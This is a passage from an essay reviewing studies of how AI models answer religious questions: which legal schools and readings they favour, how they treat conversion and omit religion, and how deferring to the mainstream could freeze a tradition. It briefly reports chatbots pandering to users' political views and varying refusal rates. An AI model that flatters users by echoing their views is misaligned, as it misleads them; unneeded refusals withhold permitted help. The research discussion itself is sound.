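Companies have been asking religious groups for help with these questions. When the Vatican presented Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI in May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah said that a laboratory could not answer such questions and that religious traditions had carried them for millennia, according to the Associated Press report *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic said that month that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but it did not list the traditions. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met the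 Vatican, and Microsoft has also done religious outreach.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at Notre Dame, attended one of Anthropic's meetings with Christians of several denominations. Staff explained the models in lay terms, and the visitors then gave feedback on questions such as whether humans have souls and whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Sullivan found the discussion more rigorous than her conversations with other technology companies. ABC News does not report that the meeting changed any model.

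Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to an assumption behind such efforts, that a company can extract moral principles from religion and give them to a machine. Keane says that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book. This picture comes from religions centred on scripture, which in practice means the Abrahamic ones. Adherents live their religion in "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways, and followers of some faiths don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. A company that looks for principles in every tradition therefore favours those whose morality can be stated that way, and distorts the rest. The same objection applies to Sam Altman's idea that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views.

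Extraction could distort even Sunni law, which has more written rules than almost any other tradition. If a company reduces Sunni law to justice and compassion, a model can get from those principles to woman-led prayer in one step, without using the hadith, the meaning of *dar* or the reasoning of the schools. The principles that most traditions share are bound to be abstract, and a liberal can accept nearly all of them. A model that reasons from them could reach liberal conclusions even if every cleric the company consulted was conservative.

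Keane's objection is strong against training on a list of principles but weaker against consultation itself. Clergy can tell engineers that a question has no answer in the abstract, or that a believer should take it to a teacher. Whether training reflects anything like that depends on what the company does with its notes from the meeting.

### What the developer chose and what it inherited

Refusals result largely from developers' choices. They increase during post-training and vary a lot between models, and GPT-5's results show that a company can reduce them. Political bias in favor of particular countries also seems to come mostly from post-training, though the evidence comes from a few small models. Developers also choose the written principles they give their models.

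The lean on sex, marriage and women's roles is harder to attribute. Models from both Chinese and American developers show it, even though the two governments want very different things, so it is unlikely that each company set out to create it. One plausible source is English-language web text. Another is the sample answers used in training, including some that an American company's model wrote and other developers reused. To separate the two, researchers would have to give models the value surveys before and after each stage of training, but pretrained models answer surveys badly.

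The difference matters because accusing somebody of imposing values means accusing them of making a decision. Where a company did decide, as with refusals, believers know whom to ask, and the company can defend, publish or change its policy. Nobody decided on a lean that came with the data. But the selection claim doesn't depend on intent. If a model picks a jurist because of preferences from outside Sunni law, it isn't picking the jurist for Sunni reasons, and it makes no difference to the user whether those preferences came from an executive or from twenty years of newspapers. An inherited lean is also no longer an accident if the developer has measured it and released the model anyway.

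The remedies differ too. A company can rewrite its refusal policy and retrain the model. But telling a model to be balanced will not by itself give it arguments that nobody has digitised, and further preference training, even on balanced answers, may leave most of an existing lean in place.

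## Which readings models choose in religious questions

A model's attitude to divorce matters to a believer mainly if it affects how the model reads scripture or law. Some researchers have tested this more directly than the surveys do, by giving models a sacred text to extend, legal questions with several right answers, and imaginary users who are thinking of changing their faith. Their results vary much more than the survey results.

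### Five extra commandments and a new ending for Jonah

In an early experiment, reported in *Uncovering Theological and Ethical Biases in LLMs*, Elrod (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Zephyr to write five missing commandments. The premise came from a Mel Brooks film in which Moses comes down Mount Sinai with fifteen commandments and drops five. Each model did this twice, once at a setting that favours the most likely words and once at one that allows more variety.

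Eight of the ten lists include a commandment to protect the natural world. One from Llama 2 reads, "Thou shalt not harm the environment, neither by action nor by neglect." Both of Llama 2's lists also forbid discrimination by gender or sexual orientation, and Elrod remarks that they sometimes sound like the disclaimer at the end of a job advertisement. Elrod concludes that the models have a progressive bias, especially on the environment, social justice and inclusion.

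The experiment can't show that models import values when they speak for a tradition, because the prompt required them to write commandments in keeping with "your own spiritual and moral principles" as well as those of the original text. A model that put its own principles into the list was following instructions. The models were also not allowed to repeat any commandment in the Bible, which already covers worship, adultery, theft and much else. The Bible contains little about pollution, so pollution is a natural choice for anyone who has to add something new.

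Some of the additions aren't modern. Half of the lists include an instruction to treat strangers well, usually with the reason given in Exodus, that the Israelites were once strangers in Egypt. Elrod counts the word "stranger" as a sign of Claude 2's concern for inclusion, but it is at least as much a sign that Claude 2 had learned the Torah.

The evidence is also thin. Elrod collected one list per model at each setting and chose the categories after reading the lists, so a single phrase could make a model look distinctive. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, stands out for "enlightenment" because one of its ten commandments mentions enlightened minds. All five models are now several generations old.

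In a second task in the same study, which gave a different result, Elrod told the models to write the next chapter of the Book of Jonah. The book ends with God asking Jonah why God should not pity repentant Nineveh, and Jonah never answers. Most interpreters have thought Jonah was wrong to resent God's mercy. Others explain his anger without defending it, and some postcolonial readers think he was right, because Nineveh belonged to an empire that later destroyed the kingdom of Israel.

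The models mostly followed the prevailing interpretation. In one of Claude 2's endings, Jonah learns that he "had wrongly limited God's grace". Only Llama 2, in one of its two endings, took Jonah's objection seriously. In that ending, a boy tells Jonah that mercy is sometimes harder to understand than justice, and the story doesn't entirely resolve this.

The models interpreted the story of Jonah conventionally, even though they sounded progressive when they invented laws. A modern literature department would probably like the postcolonial reading best, but none of the endings defends Jonah as that reading does. The endings still aren't clean evidence that the models respect tradition, because a liberal who values compassion would want Jonah to accept God's mercy, just as a traditional commentator would.

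### Four schools, four right answers

Islamic law allows a better test, because the four Sunni schools disagree on many points and accept one another as valid. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026) tested 26 models on an exam in Arabic that included 800 questions with four correct options, one from each school. One question asks whether a previously married woman may marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object, while under the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali options it is invalid. The options don't name the schools and appear in random order, so a model with no preference should choose each school about 200 times.

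Gemini 3 Flash divided its answers almost evenly among the schools of Islamic law. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling 32–33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Hanafi preference comes from Gulf training data, but this is doubtful because the Hanafi school is centred in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia.

The researchers used a chi-squared test to find out which preferences might be due to chance. For each school, the test takes the squared difference between the actual and expected number of choices and divides it by the expected number. The sum across the four schools measures how uneven the choices are. With 26 models and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one false alarm, so the researchers made the threshold 26 times stricter. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference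 was still significant, with a chi-squared value of 16.06.

These figures are inconsistent. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, it chose the Hanbali ruling about 285 times, compared with the 200 expected from an even split. That school alone would add 85²/200, or about 36, to GPT-5.1's total, which is more than twice the total for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 could have missed the stricter threshold only if fewer than about 250 of its answers were counted. Some models may therefore have firmer preferences than the paper concludes, though they would still favor different schools.

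Even a strong preference for one school would be weak evidence of liberal values, because no school is the most liberal on everything. Hanafi law lets an adult woman arrange her own marriage, but traditionally gave a wife very few grounds for asking a court to end it. Maliki law requires a guardian for the marriage but gave wives many more grounds for divorce, and in 1939 the legislature of British India adopted Maliki rules to help Hanafi wives. Hanbali jurists, who have a reputation for strictness, let a bride stipulate in her contract that her husband will not take a second wife. Benard's advice to promote the Hanafis as the more liberal school did not account for such differences. About a third of the exam's legal questions concern prayer, where it is often unclear which answer a liberal would prefer.

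The exam also leaves out most of the readings that reformers rely on. Its legal questions come from a single encyclopedia of the four schools, so Abu Thawr's view of woman-led prayer could not have been among the options. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that relying on this source limits their coverage of minority opinions and contemporary reasoning.

Ignorance may explain some of the apparent preferences. Models with higher scores on the exam tended to choose among the schools more evenly (a correlation of −0.38 between accuracy and bias), and models sometimes gave one school's ruling when asked for another's. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), which also tested rulings by school, found models significantly more reliable in English than in Arabic. A model that gives Hanbali law when asked for Maliki law is wrong, but its answer is not necessarily more liberal.

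In a much smaller test for the Berlin research institute ZMO, described in *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, Holm put three questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. The models gave different answers when asked whether Islamic law permits non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country to drink alcohol. ChatGPT answered that it does under certain conditions, DeepSeek that the prohibition is universal, and Le Chat that it depends on national law. ChatGPT and DeepSeek cited the same medieval work, Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni*, for opposite conclusions. Holm criticised ChatGPT for missing dissenting Hanafi views and DeepSeek for including too little on counter-opinions.

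Here the American model was more permissive than the Chinese one, as we would expect if AI systems import Western values. But Holm collected only one answer per model and was the only scorer, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Usul.ai, a specialist tool that searches Islamic texts before it answers, scored highest, with 8 points out of 9. ChatGPT scored 4. Usul.ai's answers may be better sourced but still reflect someone's choice of texts, since one of the libraries it searches is al-Maktaba al-Shamila, the collection with a conservative Sunni background.

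### Sunni and Shia answers

The four schools are all Sunni, so a model could treat them equally and still neglect Shia Islam. *SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 88 questions, each with one Sunni and one Shia answer. DeepSeek-V3 chose the Shia answer 56.2% of the time in English but the Sunni answer 59.7% of the time in Hindi. GPT-4o also switched, choosing the Shia answer 51.9% of the time in English and the Sunni answer 55.8% of the time in Hindi.

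The English preferences are too small to mean much. On 88 questions, 56.2% is a split of about 49 to 39, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The models' closeness to an even split is more interesting, because the great majority of Muslims are Sunni. A model that always gave the most common view among Muslims would have chosen the Sunni answer nearly every time.

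Stating the user's country had a far larger effect. Prompted in English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the Sunni answer 9.1% of the time for a user from Iran and 64.4% of the time for a user from Saudi Arabia. Smaller models adapted less. Llama 3.2 3B, answering in Hindi, gave Sunni answers about 78% of the time to the Iranian user and 80% of the time to the Saudi user.

Maheshwari and colleagues describe the change as adapting to the user's region, and most Iranians would get an answer from their own branch of Islam. But Iran has millions of Sunni citizens and Saudi Arabia has a large Shia minority, and these users would get the majority's answer when they asked about Islam. Choosing a reading by its local popularity isn't liberal, but it also ignores the tradition's own reasons for preferring one reading to another.

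Language can also affect which religion a model mentions. Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?*, tested models in English and Bengali on norms from Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism and Islam. The models leaned towards Islam even when a question was neutral between religions, and more so in Bengali, most of whose speakers are Muslim. We would not expect this pattern if the models had a general Western lean.

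### When models leave religion out

Believers also complain that models don't offer a religious reading in the first place. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) is the study behind the Axios report that models seldom bring religion into everyday advice. The researchers took most of their questions from real ChatGPT conversations and used another model to check each answer for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. Across the 27 models tested, an average of about 8% of answers contained one.

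The 8% figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 on which the models' behaviour differed most from what Americans expected. This makes the benchmark useful for tracking whether models improve, but makes the figure a poor estimate of how often models mention religion in ordinary advice.

The survey of expectations is also a weak guide to what people want from a chatbot. Wingate and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people and say whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The average response was around "maybe". One of the resulting questions was how old the universe is. GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years, and the paper presents this as an omission because the answer doesn't mention creation narratives. The paper also describes an answer about past mistakes as silent on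 religion, although that answer suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

The paper also contradicts itself about where the omissions are worst. Its abstract says that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones about grief or marriage. In its results, however, grief is among the higher-scoring themes, and meaning and purpose are among the lower-scoring ones. Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) reports just 3% for existential questions. It is therefore unproven that models treat religion as philosophy rather than as practical help.

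The gap between expectation and behaviour is wide enough that models probably still have some secular tendency after these corrections. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules, and suspect that the tendency emerged without anyone designing it. But leaving religion out of an answer is different from importing a liberal or Western reading of a tradition.

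### Advice on changing faith

If models were simply secular, we would expect them to also steer people gently out of religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a user says they have belonged to one religion all their life and now feel drawn to another. They gave 20 models each of the 182 possible moves among 14 options, including atheism and agnosticism. GPT-5.4 rated the replies from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

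A religion's preference score is the models' average rating when users want to join it minus their average rating when users want to leave it. Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the highest scores. Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest.

Models rarely told users what to do, but their tone could differ a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about the group's "well-documented history of failed prophecies". It asked a Catholic drawn to Buddhism whether they had explored Catholic contemplative traditions as thoroughly. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu that becoming Bahá'í would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution". Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion in general, while the others tended to encourage it. Grok 4.20 treated religions more unequally than any other model did.

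These results don't fit a simple secular bias. The odds that a model would support leaving were about twice as high for atheism as for Catholicism. Models were also fairly supportive of people who wanted to become atheists, but they were more supportive of atheists who wanted to leave atheism. All six models that Israelsen and colleagues examined more closely favoured Catholicism, the only option on which they all leaned the same way.

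A liberal bias doesn't explain the ranking well either. Most mainline Protestant churches in America ordain women, and several marry same-sex couples. The Catholic Church does neither, yet Catholicism scored higher. The warnings about Jehovah's Witnesses could reflect a liberal dislike of groups that control their members, but many conservative Christians would give the same warnings.

Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training plays a crucial role, because they found larger differences between the models than they would expect from pretraining data alone. That is plausible, but companies also use different pretraining data, and the study didn't compare models before and after post-training.

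The paper doesn't call the differences bias. Some religions don't seek converts, and some are hard to join or leave, so a sensible adviser might treat them differently too. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), which publicized the work, was less careful and referred to "clear and consistent biases". The study came from researchers at the B. H. Roberts Foundation and at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Latter-day Saints were among the study's 14 options.

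### Disputed teachings

Critics mostly object to how models interpret teachings that reformers and traditionalists dispute, such as those on women's roles, sexuality, apostasy and caste. This is a separate issue from which religion a model favours. Some studies cover these teachings, but most of their evidence doesn't measure which reading a model chooses.

For Christianity, the closest tests come from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network. Graham's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2025) evaluated seven models on core questions such as whether God exists and whether Jesus rose from the dead. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) reports that two nudged users towards Christianity, two nudged them away and three gave pluralist answers. The most orthodox answers came from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, so orthodoxy does not seem to depend on having a Christian or Western developer.

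*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026) extended the work to 46 models and added ethical questions. Scores on these questions changed significantly when the prompt included "according to Christianity", so an auditor who omits the phrase partly measures a model's default morality rather than its reading of Christianity. The Chinese models no longer had an advantage in theological reliability.

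Graham and Noble regard pluralism as an unhelpful default on basic questions. Their complaint is fair when a model doesn't say whether Christians believe in the resurrection. But when a question divides Christians, setting out several positions may be the accurate answer. A Catholic answer, or a reformist one with a long history, may also score lower on an evangelical benchmark because it isn't evangelical.

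The closest Islamic equivalent has the same limitation. *IslamTrust* (Lahmar, Arafat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models agree with ethical principles on which the Sunni schools have reached consensus. Its answers come mainly from two fatwa websites, IslamQA.info and IslamQA.org. GPT-4 agreed with only 66.5% of them, and Maheshwari and colleagues report that models frequently fell back on secular norms. This is some of the most direct evidence of outside values in answers about Islam, but it seems to be out of date, because five of seven systems in *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) scored between 94% and 96% on the same test.

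Newer systems can therefore usually recognise the mainstream answer in a list. This doesn't show that they would give it unprompted. The test also scores agreement with the consensus as correct, so a model could get full marks without knowing of any jurists who dissent.

Recent evidence suggests that a model may judge a mainstream teaching on women's roles by an outside standard. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared how models and human annotators judged sexism in Arabic comments. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist 89 comments that the smaller, specially trained models classified correctly. Of these, 35 prescribed religious duties or modest behaviour. One, for example, told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. The annotators mostly read such comments as religious advice, though they did apply the sexist label to comments that policed women's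 modesty.

This looks like a value judgement that many believers would not share, but the model was asked to find sexism, not to speak for Islam. It might explain the obligation to wear the hijab perfectly well if a user asked what most jurists teach. The study therefore shows a possible source of imported readings, but it doesn't show that the model imports them when asked to speak from inside the tradition.

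The evidence on the other disputes is less directly relevant. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a filter for Arabic models and lists apostasy, homosexuality, male guardianship and inheritance among the subjects that need cultural awareness. It addresses whether an answer suits the culture, but not which of the tradition's readings the answer favours. The work on caste that Maheshwari and colleagues cite looks for stereotypes about groups of people, and does not examine whether a model's answers about Hindu teaching agree with the defenders of caste or with its Hindu critics.

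Little research on AI bias addresses religion. Another study by the same group of universities examined more than 12,000 papers on AI bias. Baylor University says 0.2% of them address religious bias, while Deseret News says less than 0.02%, which would be two or three papers.

None of the studies above asks a model about a disputed teaching and compares the answer with the documented range of readings inside the tradition. Apostasy would suit such a study because the range is well known. The classical Sunni schools prescribed death for a man who left Islam and refused to return. Later jurists also recorded the opinion of Ibrahim al-Nakha'i, an early scholar from Kufa, that an apostate should have unlimited time to repent, and many modern Muslim scholars reject the penalty altogether. A model's answer that Islam protects the freedom to leave may come from al-Nakha'i, the modern scholars or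 a human rights report, and an accuracy score doesn't show which.

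## How deference to the mainstream can freeze a tradition

The obvious way for a developer to keep a model from importing outside values is to make it defer to the mainstream reading. Asked about woman-led prayer, the model would state the rule of the four schools and nothing more. One such answer does little harm, but millions of people may get the same one, and some of them go on to teach and write for the next generation.

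### How an answer enters the record

The process would work like this:

1. A model reports the majority reading as the tradition's view and leaves out the dissent.
2. Learners with no other source adopt that reading, including some whose families or congregations hold a minority one.
3. These learners preach, teach and write, so new sermons and websites mention the minority reading less often than old ones did.
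4. Developers train later models on that record, and later believers read it. To both, the majority looks larger than it used to be.

The second step matters most. A minority reading normally survives because the parents and teachers who hold it pass it on. A student whose mosque has an unusual practice may now ask a chatbot about it before asking the imam, and be told that Islam teaches the opposite.

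Research on scientists provides some evidence for the third step. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which scientists who used AI published and were cited three to five times as much, while science as a whole covered fewer topics. It also reports that using AI can change the conclusions scientists draw. Nobody seems to have checked whether sermons are changing in the same way. On the fourth step, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use language models to write training data for new ones. A model's answer can therefore enter a later model's training data even if no believer repeats it.

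### A worked example

Suppose that 30% of believers hold a minority reading, and that 30% of each new generation learns about the question only from a model. Everyone else learns from people, who pass on both readings in proportion to their current support. If *m* is the minority's share now and *r* is the share of the model's learners who come away with the minority reading, then

next generation's share = 0.7 × *m* + 0.3 × *r*

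If a model gives only the majority reading, *r* is zero and the minority's share is multiplied by 0.7 each time. If the model describes each reading in proportion to its support, and its learners divide the same way, *r* equals *m* and the share doesn't change. If the model presents the two readings as equals, its learners split evenly and *r* is 50%.

| Generation | Majority only | Proportional | Equal treatment |
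|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 21% | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 43% |
| 4 | 7% | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 30% | 47% |

Judging by the last column, a model that always gives both sides equal treatment still influences a tradition. It moves believers towards the minority reading for no reason internal to the tradition, which is close to what traditionalists mean by an import.

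The numbers are invented, and several assumptions behind them could be wrong. Five generations is well over a century, and no company will keep one policy for that long. Minority communities may also be more committed than average and keep their children away from chatbots.

Another assumption is that everyone hears the same answer, but models tend to adjust political answers to the user. *AI Pandering* simulated users with different political personas and found that chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. If models treat religious views the same way, they will repeat a minority reading to believers who already hold it, and the reading won't lose many followers. However, each side will hear less from the other. Ahmad warns of this in Islamic chatbots, because personalised answers remove the long exposure to disagreement that traditional study involves.

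The example also leaves no room for rediscovery. Suppose in each generation 2% of the people who would otherwise hold the majority reading find the minority one in old books and adopt it. The minority's share then levels off at about 6% instead of falling to zero. Something like this happened to Abu Thawr's opinion on prayer, which modern reformers could find because al-Mawardi had written it down. A reading can survive in a tradition with almost no adherents if somebody keeps a record of it and somebody else consults that record. A deferential model threatens the record's use more than its preservation.

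### The lock-in study

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the whole loop between models and users. It defines lock-in as a state in which a belief becomes dominant and persistent while its alternatives fade or vanish, which is close to the freezing of a tradition.

In one mathematical model, many people each make repeated noisy measurements of some unknown quantity and tell a language model what they now believe. The language model pools these beliefs and announces the result, and everyone adjusts their beliefs in response. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, even though it partly consists of what they said earlier. So they count their own opinions twice and report back with more confidence than the evidence supports, which makes the next announcement more confident still.

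Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust. With *N* − 1 people and one language model, the group is certain to settle on a false answer if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the language model puts on each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person puts on the language model's. At or below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to discount the opinion of a large group, so a bigger population does not automatically cross the threshold.

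They then simulated the loop with 100 agents that consulted an "authority", using the small model GPT-4.1 Nano to play both the agents and the authority. The agents thought the authority was an expert, but it got its beliefs from them. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. In the run on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the Supreme Court earlier, the agents' average opinion started near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at around 0.9.

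So a group can lock in a view that was not the majority's at the start. A religious community that relied on such an authority might freeze around a reformist reading as easily as a conservative one. The result doesn't contradict the worked example, in which proportional reporting was harmless, because the simulated authority summarised everyone's beliefs in a single statement, whereas a proportional report presents them separately.

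For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, though for one version this depended on the measure. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users also pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of its six results were statistically significant.

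Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. What users discuss with a chatbot may also differ from what they believe. For example, someone with settled religious views might spend a month asking about a single verse. The study provides good evidence that the loop is possible, but only weak evidence that it has already narrowed anyone's convictions.

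### Whether people are becoming more alike

Experiments since then have not found a consistent narrowing. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, most of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel. The spread of opinion rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 after the policy conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). When people had earlier discussed the same kinds of proposals with each other in deliberative polls, the spread had fallen by 0.13. On this evidence, people's opinions converge more when they talk to other citizens than when they talk to a chatbot.

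In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed AI-written text. Although the models had instructions not to recommend anything, the people who talked to them moved towards personal ambition and independence by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points relative to the readers. Most of that shift had disappeared by the next task. A given model's replies to different people had an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with 0.49–0.56 for what the people themselves wrote. Participants did not converge on a common ranking of values, but they came to differ less in how sharply they ranked one value above another.

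These findings don't fully support either side. The push was toward individualism, as critics of Western models would predict, but it was brief and left people about as different from each other as before.

Smaller studies have had mixed results. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that people's posts in online discussions became less alike when AI agents took part. Their average similarity fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) found that opinions stayed most varied in a network of people alone, while negative opinions disappeared from a network that mixed people with AI. The researchers ran each of those two networks only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

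None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the four steps, and none concerned religion. In a simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that a neutral model changed opinion more in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, possibly because it introduced a view that members rarely heard from each other. Congregations are often like-minded. A model that described several readings might therefore make a tradition more open to change, while one that deferred to the mainstream would have the most effect on small communities where a minority reading is the local norm.

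### Where answers about Islam agree

For *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had volunteers in Australia and Britain put everyday questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI. The researchers wrote 50 questions but analysed only half of them, because the responses to the rest were incomplete.

One question read, "I am confused between scholars, what should I do?" The chatbots all gave much the same advice: follow qualified scholars, be consistent, avoid extremes and don't shop around for fatwas. Their answers differed on whether Islam allows music. Some prohibited it, some allowed it as a spiritual practice in the Sufi manner, and the largest group allowed it under conditions. DeepSeek tended to be the strictest.

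The chatbots thus agreed more on how to choose a ruling than on what the ruling was. Their advice has precedent in Islam. Jurists have long condemned searching for the most lenient ruling, and plenty of imams would say the same to a confused congregant. But the effect of the advice depends heavily on who counts as qualified. In 2005 nearly all the institutions that certify Sunni scholars opposed Wadud's prayer, so a user who followed this advice would end up with the schools' rule. "Avoid extremes" isn't neutral either, since the stricter Franciscans and ibn Abd al-Wahhab both thought their contemporaries' moderation was the problem.

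Akbar and colleagues also conclude that a small number of popular websites dominate the answers, leaving too little space for minority opinions. This is plausible but unproven, because they inferred much of it from familiar phrases in the answers and did not count minority opinions. They also found that the chatbots often attributed views to unnamed "scholars" and merged separate opinions into one, which bears more directly on freezing. A student who reads only that "some scholars allow it" cannot look up the reasons or the replies, as they could if the answer named Abu Thawr.

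### Chatbots tied to approved texts

Some religious chatbots are designed to defer to the mainstream. The UAE Fatwa Council's chatbot answers common questions from what Ahmad calls a "fixed authoritative corpus". Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, which answered a set list of questions by chat. Magisterium AI, a Catholic service, bases its answers on Church documents.

With these products, users know whose teaching they are getting, and a model that must work from a text is less likely to invent a hadith. But if the people who maintain the collection omit a dissenting opinion, users won't find it however they word the question. The omission is also harder to notice than a gap on a library shelf, because the chatbot still gives a fluent answer that seems complete.

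A restricted collection of texts isn't always a mainstream one. Quranly AI and MyQuran.online answer only from the Qur'an, although most Sunni scholars would consider deriving law without the hadith a serious mistake. On woman-led prayer, such a chatbot could not use the report about Umm Waraqa, the basis of Abu Thawr's argument, or most of the material that the four schools use against it. Restricting the texts changes the method of interpretation, probably without the user realising.

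Saudi Arabia's robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca answer pilgrims' questions in several languages and, unlike the other systems, can connect a pilgrim to a human scholar by video. The pilgrim can then ask whether anyone disagrees, and the scholar may know of a book that isn't in the database.

### Whose mainstream?

A developer who has chosen deference still has to decide whom the model should defer to. Most Catholics believe they may use contraception, but the bishops teach that they may not, so a model could defer to either group and accurately present its answer as the mainstream view.

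Governments also try to decide what counts as mainstream. In 833 the caliph al-Ma'mun began requiring judges and scholars to affirm that God had created the Qur'an. The dissenter was again a traditionalist, Ahmad ibn Hanbal, after whom the Hanbali school is named. He refused and went to prison. The policy collapsed within about twenty years, and his view that the Qur'an is uncreated became Sunni orthodoxy. A chatbot that took its idea of the mainstream from the government in 833 would have given an answer that Sunnis soon came to regard as heresy.

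Nussbaum and Sen reject the simplest rule, keeping whichever values the most people share. They argue that this rule still involves a value judgement and suits a country as varied as India especially badly. They also show how popular belief can misrepresent a tradition. John Locke made fun of an Indian philosopher who rested the earth on an elephant and the elephant on a tortoise. The image comes from an old religious myth, but according to the philosopher Bimal Matilal, no classical Indian philosophical text uses it to explain what holds up the earth. Nussbaum and Sen think that describing a culture through its elite alone would be just as distorting.

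Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed something close to a head count. When Tucker Carlson asked him in September 2025 where ChatGPT's moral framework came from, Altman said it should reflect the "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025). He expected that view to change over time. Fortune (2025) reported that he conceded the balance was impossible to get perfectly right.

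Carlson then asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that was as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are. Altman replied that individual users should be free to hold that view, and that the AI shouldn't tell them they are wrong or immoral. This is a reasonable policy, but it differs from averaging people's views. It is more liberal, because it lets each person keep their own answer instead of giving everyone the same one.

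The average also depends on how much weight each person's views get. Altman spoke of both ChatGPT's users and humanity, which are different populations, and neither is the right one to average for a question about Sunni law. Muslims are about a quarter of humanity, so if everyone counted equally, non-Muslims' views on how Muslims should pray would get about three times the weight of Muslims' own. A defender could say that Altman meant general morality and would defer to each tradition on its own questions, but the developer would again have to decide who speaks for the tradition.

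### John Courtney Murray and religious liberty

Modern Catholic authorities first restrained a minority reading on religious freedom and then adopted it. Nineteenth-century popes had strongly condemned liberty of worship. In the first half of the twentieth century, most Catholic theologians taught that an ideal state would recognise the Church as the true religion and could restrict the public practice of others. They held that Catholics could accept religious freedom as a practical necessity in countries where they were a minority.

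John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit, argued that popes such as Leo XIII had been attacking specifically the continental liberalism of their day, under which the state claimed authority over all of life, including the Church. The American constitution made no such claim, since it declared the government incompetent to judge religious questions. Murray traced the idea behind this limit to Pope Gelasius I, who in 494 had distinguished the authority of priests from the power of kings.

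Murray's critics included Joseph Fenton, who edited a journal for American clergy, and Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani of the Holy Office, the Vatican department that guarded doctrine. They defended the Catholic state as settled teaching, and Murray was accused of bringing American liberalism into the Church. In 1955 his Jesuit superiors in Rome refused to let him publish another article on the subject and advised him to stop writing about it, which he did. In 1963, with the support of Cardinal Spellman of New York, he went to the Second Vatican Council as an expert and became one of the main drafters of its declaration on religious liberty, *Dignitatis Humanae*. The bishops passed it on 7 December 1965 by 2,308 votes to 70.

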